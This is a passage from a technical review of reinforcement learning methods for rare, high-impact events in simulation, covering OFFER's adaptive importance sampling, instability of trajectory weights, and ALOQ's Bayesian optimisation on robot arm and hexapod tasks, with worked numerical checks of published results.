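where the sum runs over the steps t. The last factor is the direction in which φ would have to move to make the action aₜ more likely, and uₜ is an estimate of how much better than expected that action turned out. Ciosek and Whiteson give two versions, one that computes uₜ from the rewards that followed the action and one that uses the temporal-difference error. The weight w is the probability of the episode in the true environment divided by its probability in the altered one. In mountain car it is 0.01/ψ for the shifted landscape and 0.99/(1 − ψ) for the ordinary one.

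The update of ψ aims at the lowest variance. Let G(θ) be the typical size (the root mean square) of the unweighted gradient estimate in episodes with setting θ. The mean square of the weighted estimate is then

Σ p(θ)² · G(θ)² / q(θ).

The average gradient is the same for every q, so the distribution with the smallest mean square also has the smallest variance. In that distribution, q(θ) is proportional to p(θ) · G(θ). This is the rule of sampling by contribution from the network problem, with the size of the gradient in place of the size of the return. If gradients grow in proportion to penalties, G is 1,000 in the shifted landscape and 1 in the ordinary one, and the best share of shifted episodes is 10/10.99, or about 0.91. The mean square drops from about 10,000 at the natural rate to 121. The share doesn't have to be exact, since a share of 0.8 gives a mean square of 130 and a share of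 0.5 gives 202.

G is unknown in advance, so OFFER approaches this distribution in small steps. Each episode moves ψ in the direction that would have made that episode more likely, by an amount that grows with the square of its weighted gradient. A rare episode with a huge gradient therefore raises ψ a lot, and ordinary episodes lower it a little. The two effects balance when weighted gradients from both landscapes have the same size. Because a single episode gives a very noisy estimate, the update uses Adam, a common optimiser that averages over earlier steps.

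Most earlier work on adaptive importance sampling evaluated a fixed policy, for which one good q is enough. A learning agent changes G as it improves. If learning reduced G on the shifted landscape from 1,000 to 100, the best share of shifted episodes would fall from 0.91 to 0.50. A distribution chosen for the first policy would then sample shifted episodes too often, even though the agent had largely learned to handle them.

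OFFER can only respond to events that its current q produces. In mountain car, the shift occurs about once in 100 episodes even at the natural rate, so OFFER soon encounters it. If the event had a probability of one in a million, ψ would probably stay unchanged for a very long time, unless the initial q made the event more common.

### Why one learning rate is not enough

Ciosek and Whiteson imagine two tasks that are identical except that all rewards in one are larger by a constant factor. For the same policy, the gradient is also larger by that factor, but the right change to the policy is the same, so the two tasks need different learning rates. A significant rare event creates the same difficulty within a single task, because some policy parameters may matter only in the shifted landscape and others only in the ordinary one.

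The suitable learning rate depends on the scale of the penalties. For example, if a parameter x has the loss c(x − a)²/2, where a is its best value and c is the scale of the penalties, the gradient is c(x − a). With c = 1, a learning rate of 1 takes x to a in one step. With c = 1,000, the same learning rate overshoots a by 999 times the original distance. A learning rate of 0.001 reaches a in one step when c = 1,000, but when c = 1 it closes only a thousandth of the remaining gap per step.

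Newton's method divides the gradient by the second derivative, which here is c, so the step is x − a whatever the scale of the penalties. OFFER keeps a running average of the estimated second derivative for each policy parameter and divides that parameter's gradient by it, in effect giving each parameter its own learning rate. The estimates of the gradient and second derivative both contain the factor uₜ, so both grow with the rewards and the scale cancels. A full Newton step would also use the second derivatives for every pair of parameters and invert the resulting matrix, which takes a lot of computation for a large policy. OFFER uses only the diagonal of that matrix, so a step takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient step.

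Adam also adapts the learning rate of each parameter, but Ciosek and Whiteson preferred Newton's method for the policy. Adam's step is a nonlinear function of the gradient, so a q that reduces the variance of the gradient may not reduce the variance of the step. They argue that the same q minimises both variances with Newton's method.

That argument seems to hold only when all parameters respond to the two landscapes in similar proportions. OFFER minimises the sum of the variances over all parameters, and the parameters for the shifted landscape dominate this sum because their gradients are so large. The Newton step removes that difference in scale. If each landscape has its own parameters, a calculation for the simplified example shows that the variance of the steps is smallest when each landscape makes up half of the episodes. The mean square of the steps is about 1.6 times its minimum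 when the shifted landscape's share is 0.8, and about 25 times at the natural rate, so OFFER's criterion still gives most of the benefit.

### Four experiments

Ciosek and Whiteson averaged every result over 48 runs. Their baseline uses the same policy update as OFFER, including the Newton step, but samples events at their natural rate. The comparison therefore tests the change in sampling, not the learning-rate method.

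In the first version of the task, the agent can tell which landscape it is in and has separate features for each. This is easier than the usual setting, where θ is hidden. The baseline's overall penalty hardly changed during training. When Ciosek and Whiteson plotted the two kinds of episode separately, they found that the baseline had been learning, but only on the ordinary episodes that made up most of its data. Those episodes contribute so little to the expected penalty that the improvement doesn't show on a logarithmic plot of the total. An experimenter who looked only at ordinary episodes would have seen a healthy learning curve.

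OFFER raised the probability of the shifted landscape to about 0.8 and greatly reduced the overall penalty. It learned more slowly than the baseline on ordinary episodes, which then made up only about a fifth of its data.

The second version gives the agent the same features in both landscapes, so it cannot tell which one it is in and needs a single policy that balances the two. OFFER raised the probability of the rare event to about 0.9. It was slower than the baseline on ordinary episodes at first but soon caught up, although only about one episode in ten was ordinary by then. The landscapes are similar enough that skills learned in one help in the other.

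The weights matter more in this version because the two landscapes share features, so the policy is a compromise that depends on how often each landscape occurs. If the features were separate, the best way to drive in one landscape would not depend on how often the other occurs. In the simplified example, the shifted landscape has about 10 times as much influence on the expected penalty as the ordinary one. If it made up 90% of training episodes and no weights were applied, it would have 9,000 times as much influence, and performance in the ordinary landscape would have almost no effect on the policy.

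In both versions, OFFER can adjust only the probability of the event itself, so there is little for it to learn. A third version has four settings. Two control the probabilities of two triggers, and the landscape shifts only if both occur. The other two control the probabilities of slippery and jittery conditions, which matter less. OFFER again did better than the baseline. It raised the probabilities of both triggers, while the other two settings ended up at different values from run to run, as one would expect of settings that hardly affect the variance. This is the best evidence that OFFER can identify which settings matter, although the experimenters had included the right ones among the four.

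*Off-Environment RL with Rare Events*, a shorter 2016 workshop version by Ciosek and Whiteson, plots the learning curves over about 60,000 steps for the version of mountain car with separate features and 120,000 for the other two versions. A fourth experiment, over 30,000 steps, uses a simulated robot arm with three joints. The penalty grows with the distance between the tip of the arm and a target. A wall is usually well away from the arm but occasionally close to it, and hitting it brings a large penalty. OFFER learned a policy that avoids the wall even when it is close, while the baseline failed to solve the task.

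The tests lack a useful comparison with a training run that produces the shifted landscape in half of all episodes, with the correct weights. Such a run would need no second optimisation. By the figures above, it would reduce the mean square of the gradient from 10,000 to 202, where the best possible value is 121. In the tests with one setting, most of OFFER's advantage may therefore come from producing the event often, and only a little from learning how often to produce it. Learning q is more valuable when nobody knows which of several settings to change.

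### What the convergence result promises

Ciosek and Whiteson prove that OFFER converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy, and that ψ converges to a local minimum of the variance. The proof needs nine assumptions. The distribution q must not rule out any episode. The learning rate must shrink over time, but slowly enough that the policy can still reach a local optimum. Extreme values of the gradient estimates and of the inverted second derivatives must not be too common, and the estimated second derivatives must be positive. If the method uses temporal-difference errors, the form of the value estimate must suit the form of the policy.

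The theorem's strongest assumptions are that the policy starts and stays in a region around the optimum where the expected penalty is bowl-shaped and has a bounded third derivative. The theorem therefore covers only the last part of the descent, not how the policy reaches that region. The policy could still settle on a mediocre compromise that no small change would improve, even though a much better policy exists.

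The result holds for any q that satisfies the assumptions, and Ciosek and Whiteson remark that a poor choice only slows convergence. The natural distribution p can satisfy them too, so the theorem may also apply to the baseline whose overall penalty hardly changed. The case for OFFER rests on speed, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments, since the theorem gives no rate. In practice, a slow method can be as bad as one that fails. According to *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling*, a badly chosen sampling distribution can degrade performance catastrophically.

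### Why weights become unstable over long episodes

The shifted landscape needs only one weight per episode because the simulator draws it once. OFFER's general formula also allows q to change how the environment behaves at every later step. The weight is then a product:

w = p(s₁)/q(s₁) · Π p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) / q(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ).

In *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the later version of *Contextual Policy Optimisation*, Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018) object that this formula requires a full transition model. Many simulators return the next state without giving its probability, so they could not run OFFER on their simulated four-legged robot task. On another task, where an agent walks towards a cliff edge whose position is uncertain, they had no formula for the derivative of q with respect to ψ. OFFER did run on their half-cheetah task, but it learned a policy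 that ignored the rare event.

No transition model is needed if the simulator records its random draws and q changes only those draws. The weight is then a ratio of p(θ) to q(θ) for each draw, because everything else cancels, as it does in REASA.

Recording the draws does not address the other objection of Paul and colleagues, that the weights can become unstable if θ affects any transition after the initial state. Suppose a simulator draws the wind anew at every step. A strong gust has a natural probability of 0.01, and training raises it to 0.1. A step with a gust has weight 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and a calm step has weight 0.99/0.9 = 1.1. Both weights are moderate, but their product over successive steps soon becomes unstable.

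| Steps in the episode | Weight with the typical number of gusts | Weight with no gusts | Mean square of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 117 | 74 |
| 100 | 0.0000005 | 13,800 | 5,500 |

The average weight is 1 in every row. In the last row, a typical episode has ten gusts and a weight near zero, so the average depends on a few unusually calm episodes. Importance sampling was meant to remove this kind of dependence on rare episodes. About one episode in 38,000 has no gusts. The mean square of the weight is roughly the number of weighted episodes needed to replace one unweighted episode, so 10,000 weighted episodes of 100 steps can replace only about two unweighted ones. The problem is worse for OFFER's update of ψ, because it uses the square of the weighted gradient.

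Paul and colleagues also doubt that minimum variance is the right goal, since the q with the least noisy gradient may not be the one from which the policy learns fastest. The calculation for separate features is a small example, with a best share of 0.91 for the gradient and 0.5 for the step.

The weights can also collapse to zero or explode when training against an adversary, and *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) uses several remedies. One is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to that step. This keeps the estimate unbiased, and in the gust example the reward at step 10 would have the mild weights of the second row, although the reward at step 100 would still have the full product. Another is to divide by the sum of the weights, which adds a bias that vanishes as data accumulate. The method also truncates some weights, and it strengthens the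 adversary gradually so that the two distributions stay close early in training. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* points to work that weights states instead of whole trajectories, which avoids the long product and can reduce the variance substantially.

### Recent methods that adapt simulator settings

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the recent method closest to OFFER. They train a small neural network on the outcomes of earlier episodes to score how likely the current policy is to fail in a given setting. The settings include 10,000 terrain patches for a four-legged robot and 1,331 possible pushes on a simulated robot arm. The distribution q favours high-scoring settings but gives every setting some probability. Training then redraws the stored episodes in proportion to p/q,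 which approximately restores the true frequencies. In the tests with several rounds of training, new episodes update the scores, so q changes with the policy.

He and colleagues derive the same ideal as above, with q proportional to the natural probability times the size of the gradient, but they substitute the risk of failure for the size of the gradient. A higher risk of failure doesn't always mean a larger gradient, because some failures happen under any policy and a near miss may be more instructive than a crash. The driving research they build on uses both near misses and crashes for training, and according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulation.

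The clearest comparison from He and colleagues used two manipulation tasks with a simulated arm and the same optimiser configuration for both training methods. After 12 rounds, the failure rate was 2.34% with risk-guided settings and 3.36% with random ones. They did not separate the effect of choosing the settings from that of the p/q correction, so it isn't clear how much the correction contributed.

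Weights also cannot supply ordinary episodes that the training data lack. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household-style manipulation, the policy trained on risky scenes failed in 2.13% of episodes when used alone, compared with 1.87% for the original policy. He and colleagues therefore keep both policies and switch to the one trained on risky scenes only when the risk score is high, which reduced the failure rate to 1.40%. The switch needs information about the scene that the policy itself may not have, and in this benchmark the simulator provided that information.

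They also tested a real arm that picks up a banana. The estimated failure rate was 3.72% with their method and 8.53% for a policy trained on random scenes with the same kind of switch. These figures are imprecise, even though each trial had a single starting scene, because the 50 trials were weighted unequally and provided only as much information as about 12 equally weighted ones.

All of these corrections require p, and often q as well. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) considers how well a policy trained in simulation will do in the real world, where the distribution of states is unknown. Even the simulator's distribution can only be approximated.

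Other recent methods choose settings by difficulty. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) selects randomised tasks by their predicted difficulty for the current policy. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) trains a driving policy more often on scenarios with a low predicted chance of success, and requires each generated scenario to have a safe way out. Without weights, such training suits a designer who cares more about robustness than about the highest expected return.

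## A robot arm that may hit a wall or break a joint

REASA and OFFER simulate rare events more often than they naturally occur, and use weights of p/q to restore the correct average. ALOQ, short for alternating optimisation and quadrature, needs no weights. Paul and colleagues introduced it in a 2016 preprint, which became a conference paper in 2018. The method fits a statistical model that predicts the return of any policy under any setting of θ, and averages these predictions using the natural probabilities p(θ). The simulator can therefore run whichever settings improve the model most.

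The experimenter must know p(θ) and be able to set θ, but doesn't need to know whether any setting is an SRE. ALOQ is meant for simulators so slow that a few hundred runs use up the whole budget.

### Gaussian processes, Bayesian optimisation and Bayesian quadrature

A Gaussian process fits a curve or surface to data and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, and a number called the lengthscale sets how near two inputs must be to count as similar. Suppose the model starts with a prediction of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 everywhere, and a first trial, free of noise, returns 8. At a distance of d lengthscales from that trial, the new prediction and its standard deviation are

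8 · exp(−d²/2) and 10 · √(1 − exp(−d²)).

Half a lengthscale away, the model predicts 7.1 with a standard deviation of 4.7. Two lengthscales away, it predicts 1.1 with a standard deviation of 9.9, so the trial provides almost no information there. The second formula does not contain the 8, so as long as the lengthscale and the overall variance stay fixed, the program can calculate how much a trial will reduce the uncertainty before running it.

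Bayesian optimisation commonly chooses as its next trial the input with the highest μ + κσ, where μ is the prediction, σ is its standard deviation and κ is a constant that rewards exploration. With κ = 1.5, a policy with a predicted return of 8 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 12.5, so it gets a trial before a policy with a predicted return of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, which scores 11.5. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) write in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that tens of trials may be enough to tune a controller this way, while deep reinforcement learning typically takes millions of interactions.

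Bayesian quadrature uses the model to estimate an average, here J(π). The estimate is the sum of the predicted returns of π under each setting of θ, weighted by p(θ). *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) explains that plain sampling typically has to draw its settings from p(θ), whereas Bayesian quadrature can use settings from any distribution. This is possible because Bayesian quadrature uses p(θ) only when averaging the predictions. It also needs significantly fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy, which *BayesSum* (2025) attributes to the smoothness of the function. Returns are not smooth at the point where an arm starts to hit a wall, so ALOQ may not have this advantage.

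### The loop

ALOQ starts from a small set of trials and then repeats five steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to all trials so far, with both the policy and θ as inputs.
2. Use it to estimate J for any candidate policy, together with the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. Choose the policy with the highest μ + κσ, where μ and σ now refer to J.
4. For this policy, choose the setting θ that would leave the least uncertainty about J, and run the simulator.
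5. Find the policy with the highest estimated J among those already tried, choose a setting for it by the same rule, and run the simulator again.

The last step guards against a policy that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. When the budget runs out, ALOQ returns the tried policy with the highest estimated J. (For discrete θ, the printed formula for J gives all settings the same weight. This is correct only if they are equally likely or if the list of settings is itself a sample from p(θ). Otherwise each setting needs the weight p(θ).)

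The rule in step 4 doesn't automatically favour rare settings. Suppose θ has an ordinary value with probability 0.95 and a rare one with probability 0.05, and the model's errors under the two are independent, with standard deviations s₀ and s₁. The variance of the estimate of J is then

(0.95 · s₀)² + (0.05 · s₁)².

If s₀ and s₁ are equal, a trial in the ordinary setting removes nearly all of this variance. The rare setting takes priority only when s₀ is less than a nineteenth of s₁. ALOQ can reach this point because the ordinary return usually changes smoothly from one policy to the next, so a few dozen trials may leave little uncertainty about it. The size of a disaster matters only indirectly, because a huge return changes the lengthscales and overall variance, which ALOQ re-estimates after every step. For an event with a probability of one in a million, s₀ would have to fall below a millionth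 of s₁, so ALOQ might never try it.

### Why ALOQ warps its inputs

The usual Gaussian process has one lengthscale per input, so it assumes that the return changes at about the same rate everywhere. Significant rare events violate this assumption, because the return may hardly vary over most positions of a wall and then drop by thousands within a centimetre. A long lengthscale smooths the drop away, while a short one makes the model treat every setting as unrelated to its neighbours, which wastes trials on the flat part.

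ALOQ therefore stretches some parts of each input's range and squeezes others before it fits the model. This transformation, Beta warping, uses the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and maps the range from 0 to 1 onto itself. With parameters 2 and 1, for example, it turns an input u into u², so the interval from 0.9 to 1 becomes 0.19 wide and the interval from 0 to 0.1 becomes 0.01 wide. With both parameters equal to 3, it stretches the middle fifth of the range to cover about 37% of the range. ALOQ estimates the parameters from the trials, together with the lengthscales.

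A warp with two parameters cannot magnify two narrow bands in the interior of the range. ALOQ also warps each input separately, which does not suit a danger zone that depends on a combination of joint angles.

### A test function whose best policy moves

Paul and colleagues designed an artificial function, F-SRE2, in which a rare event changes the best policy. The policy is a single number x between −2 and 2, and θ lies between −1 and 1. The return is

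sin²x + 2cos θ + 200 · cos(2x) · (0.2 − min(0.2, |θ|)).

The last term is zero unless |θ| is below 0.2. The band |θ| ≤ 0.2 contains 21 of the 101 possible settings, but their total probability is only about 4.2%. Outside the band, sin²x is the only term that depends on x, so the best policies there are x = 1.57 and x = −1.57.

Inside the band, the last term can be as large as 40 in either direction. Each setting there has probability 0.002, and the values of 0.2 − |θ| add up to 2, so the term contributes 0.002 × 200 × 2 = 0.8 times cos(2x) to the average. Since sin²x equals 0.5 − 0.5cos(2x), the part of J that depends on x is

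0.5 − 0.5cos(2x) + 0.8cos(2x) = 0.5 + 0.3cos(2x).

This is highest at x = 0 and lowest at x = 1.57. The policy that is best in about 96% of cases is therefore the worst on average.

| Policy x | Return at θ = 0.5 | Return at θ = 0 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 42 | 2.41 |
| 1.57 | 2.8 | −37 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.6 | −23 | 1.92 |

(The printed probabilities add up to 100.2%, presumably because of rounding, and the values of J rescale them to 100%.)

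Over 20 runs, ALOQ reached a median J of 2.407, almost the maximum. The comparison method, naïve search, is ordinary Bayesian optimisation that draws θ from p(θ) and treats its effect as noise. Its median and both quartiles were 1.917. J has this value at the two edges of the allowed range, x = 2 and x = −2, so naïve search probably ended at one of them in most runs.

Naïve search must have sampled the event, since about eight of its 200 simulator calls fall inside the band. But the policies differ in J by at most 0.6, while a single return at x = 0 or x = 1.57 has a standard deviation of about 4.6. Separating the averages of these two policies by two standard errors would take about 460 calls at each. With so much noise, the search may have done little more than follow a spurious slope to the edge.

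Stenger and colleagues warn that outliers make a Gaussian process's predictions much less accurate when it assumes normally distributed noise. A common remedy is to assume noise with heavier tails, which makes the predictions less sensitive to extreme results. This is likely to make matters worse for SREs, because the extreme results contain the information that should change the policy.

### The wall

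The first robot task resembles OFFER's arm experiment, with a simulated three-joint arm and a wall that is occasionally close. A policy is a set of three joint angles, the cost is 100 times the distance from the tip of the arm to a target, and θ is the position of the wall.

In the 2020 journal version by Paul and colleagues, the wall has 20 possible positions. The three furthest from the arm have a probability of 27.33% each, the next seven 1.5% each, and the ten nearest 0.75% each. A collision carries a penalty of 2,500. The joint angles that define the target lead to a collision in 12% of cases, so collisions would add an average penalty of 300. The arm cannot reach the target without entering the region where the wall may be, so a good policy has to stop short of the target.

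The experimenters ran each method 20 times. The median expected cost was 8.9 for ALOQ, 40.0 for naïve search and 28.3 for TRPO. Even a policy that hits the wall only when the wall is in its nearest position has an average cost of at least 0.0075 × 2,500 = 18.75, so a policy with a cost of 8.9 never hits it. That policy leaves the arm's tip about 0.09 units from the target, while the arm's horizontal reach spans about 1.4 units.

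The conference paper, but not the journal version, describes TRPO's final policy as relatively likely to collide, which is hard to reconcile with these costs. If each collision costs 2,500, a policy with a cost of 28.3 can collide in at most about 1.1% of episodes, compared with 12% for a policy that goes straight for the target. TRPO apparently learned to avoid the wall in almost all of its positions, but still found a worse compromise than ALOQ.

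### The joint

The second task has no wall, but the arm's first joint may break. If the joint's angle is between 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, it has a 5% chance of breaking, which brings a penalty of 2,000. The angles that define the target put this joint at 0.4. In the simulator, ALOQ can set the probability of a breakage to any value between 0 and 1.

Any policy that always uses the risky angles has an expected cost of at least 0.05 × 2,000 = 100. ALOQ's median was 7.7, so it kept the joint out of the risky range and still got close to the target. Naïve search had a median of 100.6, which is the expected cost of a policy that ignores the risk and places the tip almost exactly on the target. TRPO did worse, with a median of 148.0.

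Paul and colleagues suggest that naïve search, REINFORCE and an older method described below settled on poor policies because they had not encountered any breakages. This seems unlikely for naïve search, because the plots for this task extend to 100 simulator calls, and 100 calls with risky angles would all pass without a breakage only 0.6% of the time. Naïve search may instead have chosen a poor policy because it tested most policies only once. A risky policy gets through a single test without a breakage 95% of the time, and the result then doesn't reflect the risk.

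A lack of breakages during training would not fully explain TRPO's result. Its cost of 148 fits a policy that runs the 5% risk and also misses the target by about half a unit. A learner that never experienced a breakage should at least have reached the target, as TRPO did when the experimenters removed the risk. The breakages probably disrupted TRPO's learning without teaching it to avoid the dangerous angles.

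### What each part of ALOQ contributes

The experimenters also ran three reduced versions of ALOQ. One draws θ at random from p(θ) but still includes it in the model, one omits the warping, and one omits the second test of the current best policy. Like ALOQ, the older method by Williams, Santner and Notz (2000) alternates between choosing a policy and choosing θ, but it takes much longer to compute and works only when θ is discrete.

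| Method | Wall: median cost (middle half of runs) | Joint: median cost (middle half of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 8.9 (7.6 to 22.3) | 7.7 (4.6 to 16.7) |
| ALOQ with random θ | 16.4 (12.8 to 25.1) | 15.4 (6.6 to 102.7) |
| ALOQ without warping | 17.3 (13.6 to 21.0) | 18.9 (5.8 to 34.0) |
| ALOQ without re-testing | 74.1 (13.7 to 221.9) | 17.1 (8.0 to 110.0) |
| Naïve search | 40.0 (26.7 to 42.1) | 100.6 (13.2 to 106.7) |
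| Williams, Santner and Notz | 36.8 (28.3 to 65.2) | 100.5 (26.3 to 103.2) |
| REINFORCE | 32.3 (22.0 to 41.5) | 94.5 (61.7 to 97.2) |
| TRPO | 28.3 (27.8 to 28.6) | 148.0 (146.0 to 150.0) |

Re-testing mattered most in the wall task, where ALOQ without it did worse than naïve search. On F-SRE2, which has a single policy parameter, ALOQ without re-testing reached a median J of 2.405, practically the same as the full method.

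The benefit of choosing θ actively is clearest on F-SRE2. The version with random θ had a median of 1.917, no better than naïve search, although its model included θ. The version without warping reached 2.261. In the wall task, random θ gave a higher median cost than active selection, but the ranges overlap considerably, and with 20 runs the size of the difference is uncertain. In the joint task, active selection mainly made the results more reliable. With random θ, the best quarter of runs had costs of at most 6.6, but at least a quarter had costs above 100. With active selection, three quarters of the runs had costs of at most 16.7.

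ALOQ is less useful when there is no rare event. On Hartmann 6, a standard test function without one, it reached a median of 0.937, while the method of Williams, Santner and Notz reached 1.100 (higher is better).

The comparisons omit the most obvious way to use a simulator with adjustable settings, which is to run each policy in every setting and weight the returns by p(θ). In the joint task this takes two calls per policy, one with a breakage and one without, so 100 calls would give the exact J of 50 policies. In the wall task it takes 20 calls per policy, so 150 calls would cover only seven policies. Sharing information between policies is therefore easier to justify in the wall task than in the joint task.

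### Ten thousand calls without recovery

Policy gradient methods need far more data than Bayesian optimisation, so a comparison over 100 or 200 simulator calls would put them at a disadvantage. Paul and colleagues therefore gave TRPO and REINFORCE 10,000 calls on each arm task, in 2,000 batches of five episodes. Both methods solved the tasks when the wall or the risk of breakage was removed. With the rare events present, they quickly settled on poor policies. The published curves stop at 1,000 calls because neither method improved after that.

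The size of TRPO's neural network does not seem to explain the failure. For the journal version, Paul and colleagues repeated the TRPO runs with two hidden layers of 5, 16 or 32 units each. The largest network did best in the wall task and the smallest in the joint task, but no size produced a good policy in either task.

The 2018 explanation is that TRPO and REINFORCE do not experience the events often enough. But they must have experienced some, because a policy that used the risky angles in all 10,000 episodes would cause about 500 breakages at a 5% risk. As in the two-policy example, ordinary batches may have outweighed those that contained the event. A batch of five risky episodes has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of containing no breakage, so only about 450 of the 2,000 updates would include one. A batch of 100 would contain at least one breakage more than 99% of the time, but neither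 version of the paper reports a test with larger batches. The runs show only that TRPO and REINFORCE failed in this configuration, not that they cannot solve the tasks.

### Limits of the method

ALOQ searches over only a few parameters. The arm's policy has three, and in an experiment with a six-legged robot the team reduced 36 parameters to six before the search began. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation on physical hardware, and the vast majority also tuned fewer than ten parameters. A neural network policy has thousands or millions. The efficiency of Bayesian optimisation depends on a designer having already found a good form for the controller, and that form limits how good the result can be.

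The computation also grows quickly with the number of trials, because fitting a Gaussian process to l trials involves inverting an l × l matrix, which takes time proportional to l³. Going from 200 trials to the 10,000 that TRPO received would multiply the time for one fit by 50³, or 125,000. ALOQ makes sense when each simulator run is slow enough to justify this computation. Otherwise, it may be better to run more simulations.

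No proof guarantees that ALOQ finds the best policy. The conference paper argues that it converges if its quadrature step converges, but the convergence results available at the time covered only quadrature that does not choose its points actively. In the journal version, Paul and colleagues add that the guarantees for Bayesian optimisation don't apply either, because they assume fixed model parameters and ALOQ re-estimates its parameters after every step. They still expect active selection to speed up convergence. Kanagawa and Hennig later proved in *Convergence Guarantees for Adaptive Bayesian Quadrature Methods* (2019) that a broad class of active methods converges to the correct integral. Their result concerns one fixed integral, so it does not by itself cover ALOQ, which changes both its policy and its model at every step.

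### From the simulator to a physical arm

ALOQ assumes that the simulator is accurate. The journal version adds TALOQ, or transferable ALOQ, which can run each trial either in the simulator or on the physical robot. The model has a third input that records where a trial took place, and the objective is J on the robot. Before each trial, TALOQ compares how much a simulated trial and a physical trial would each reduce the uncertainty about J. If the simulated trial achieves more than a chosen fraction of the physical trial's reduction, TALOQ uses the simulator. (The printed algorithm reverses this rule, but the text describes it correctly.)

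A physical arm had to strike a hanging ball so that the ball moved at 0.75 metres per second. The policy had five parameters, and the highest possible return was 100. With probability 5%, the third joint was stuck, which could ruin policies that worked on the intact arm. ALOQ, trained only in simulation, achieved a median return of 4.23 on the robot. In three runs of 200 trials each, TALOQ found policies with expected returns of 28.18, 89.18 and 93.60, after 13, 34 and 48 physical trials. Because ALOQ never trained on the robot, the comparison mostly shows how poor the simulator was. In a fully simulated version, where a second simulator replaced the physical arm, TALOQ needed fewer trials on that second simulator than ALOQ did when trained entirely on it.

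### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Like ALOQ, *Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures under Input Uncertainty* (2025) separates the design from the environment variable, but it covers the worst case and value at risk as well as the average return. Value at risk is a threshold that the outcome crosses only with a chosen probability. The paper distinguishes problems in which the experimenter can set the environment variable during the search from those in which chance always sets it. ALOQ addresses only the first kind.

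*Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) minimises CVaR, the average over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. Its algorithm first selects the design with the lowest plausible CVaR under its model. It then tests this design in a setting where the outcome is at least as uncertain as the CVaR. Like ALOQ, the algorithm needs a known or estimated distribution of the environment variable. It must also estimate its model's parameters as it runs.

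Other papers address individual limits of ALOQ. *BayesSum* extends Bayesian quadrature to discrete variables, which would suit a list of wall positions or a joint that either works or doesn't. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) combines several smaller Gaussian processes and searches within limited regions. Splitting 1,000 trials evenly among ten models would cut the time for matrix inversion about a hundredfold. One test tunes 14 parameters that control two simulated robot hands as they push objects to target locations. That is more parameters than ALOQ handled, but far fewer than a neural network has.

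Robotics has made little use of methods that actively choose environment settings. Stenger and colleagues discuss a closely related problem, in which the controller may adapt to conditions such as temperature or surface roughness. In most work on that problem, the environment determines the conditions during the search.

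## A six-legged robot with broken legs and the problem of unknown probabilities

ALOQ averages its predictions, weighted by p(θ), so its choice of policy depends on having the right probabilities. In the wall and joint tasks, the probabilities were right because the experimenters had chosen them. Paul and colleagues also ran two experiments closer to practice. In one, a six-legged robot may suffer leg damage at rates they assumed from prior experience. In the other, they had to infer an arm's unknown friction from trials.

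### An archive of gaits

The hexapod robot has three joints in each leg. Three numbers describe the repeating movement of each of the first two joints, and the third joint mirrors the second, so a gait has 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 parameters. This is too many for ALOQ, which instead chose from an archive of 12,514 gaits created in earlier work by Cully and colleagues. MAP-Elites, the algorithm that built the archive, sorts gaits by the share of time that each foot spends on the ground and keeps the best gait it finds for each combination. ALOQ used these six shares as its policy parameters.

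Cully and colleagues had designed the archive to help a robot recover from damage. The robot starts with the gait that is best for an intact body. After a leg breaks, it uses Bayesian optimisation to find an archived gait that works with the damage. The search is quick, but the robot may walk badly during the first trials. Paul and colleagues wanted the robot to start instead with the gait that has the highest expected return over all possible states of the legs.

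Because MAP-Elites scored the gaits on a model of the intact robot, the archive may lack gaits that are mediocre with six working legs but reliable with five. ALOQ could not find a missing gait even if p(θ) were known exactly.

### Single configurations are rare, but damage is not

Each of the two front and two back legs is shortened with probability 10% and missing with probability 5%, independently of the others. The middle legs always stay intact, because their failure affects the robot's movement relatively little. Four legs with three possible states each give 3⁴ = 81 configurations. The table groups them by the number of damaged legs, with probabilities calculated from the two rates.

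| Damaged legs | Configurations | Total probability | Most likely single configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| 1 | 8 | 36.8% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 24 | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 32 | 1.1% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.05% | 0.01% |

All four legs are intact only 52% of the time, so a learner that draws θ from p(θ) encounters damage in almost half of its trials. This makes the hexapod a mild test of methods for SREs. The difficulty is that the damage varies, and a gait that works with a missing front leg may fail with a shortened back leg. Running every archived gait in every configuration would take about a million simulations.

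The conference paper and the journal version each contain two conflicting descriptions of the reward. In the main text, a robot that fails to cross a finish line receives a large negative reward. In the supplementary material, it receives zero if it has not crossed the line within five seconds, and 100 + 50v if it has, where v is its average speed in metres per second. The difference could change which gait is best, because a larger penalty for failure favours slower gaits that finish more often.

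### Results in simulation and on the physical robot

ALOQ found a gait with a much higher expected return than the version that draws θ at random. The difference is likely due to noise, because a gait tested in one or two random configurations may score well by luck. A lack of damaged trials cannot explain it, since about half of the random draws include damage.

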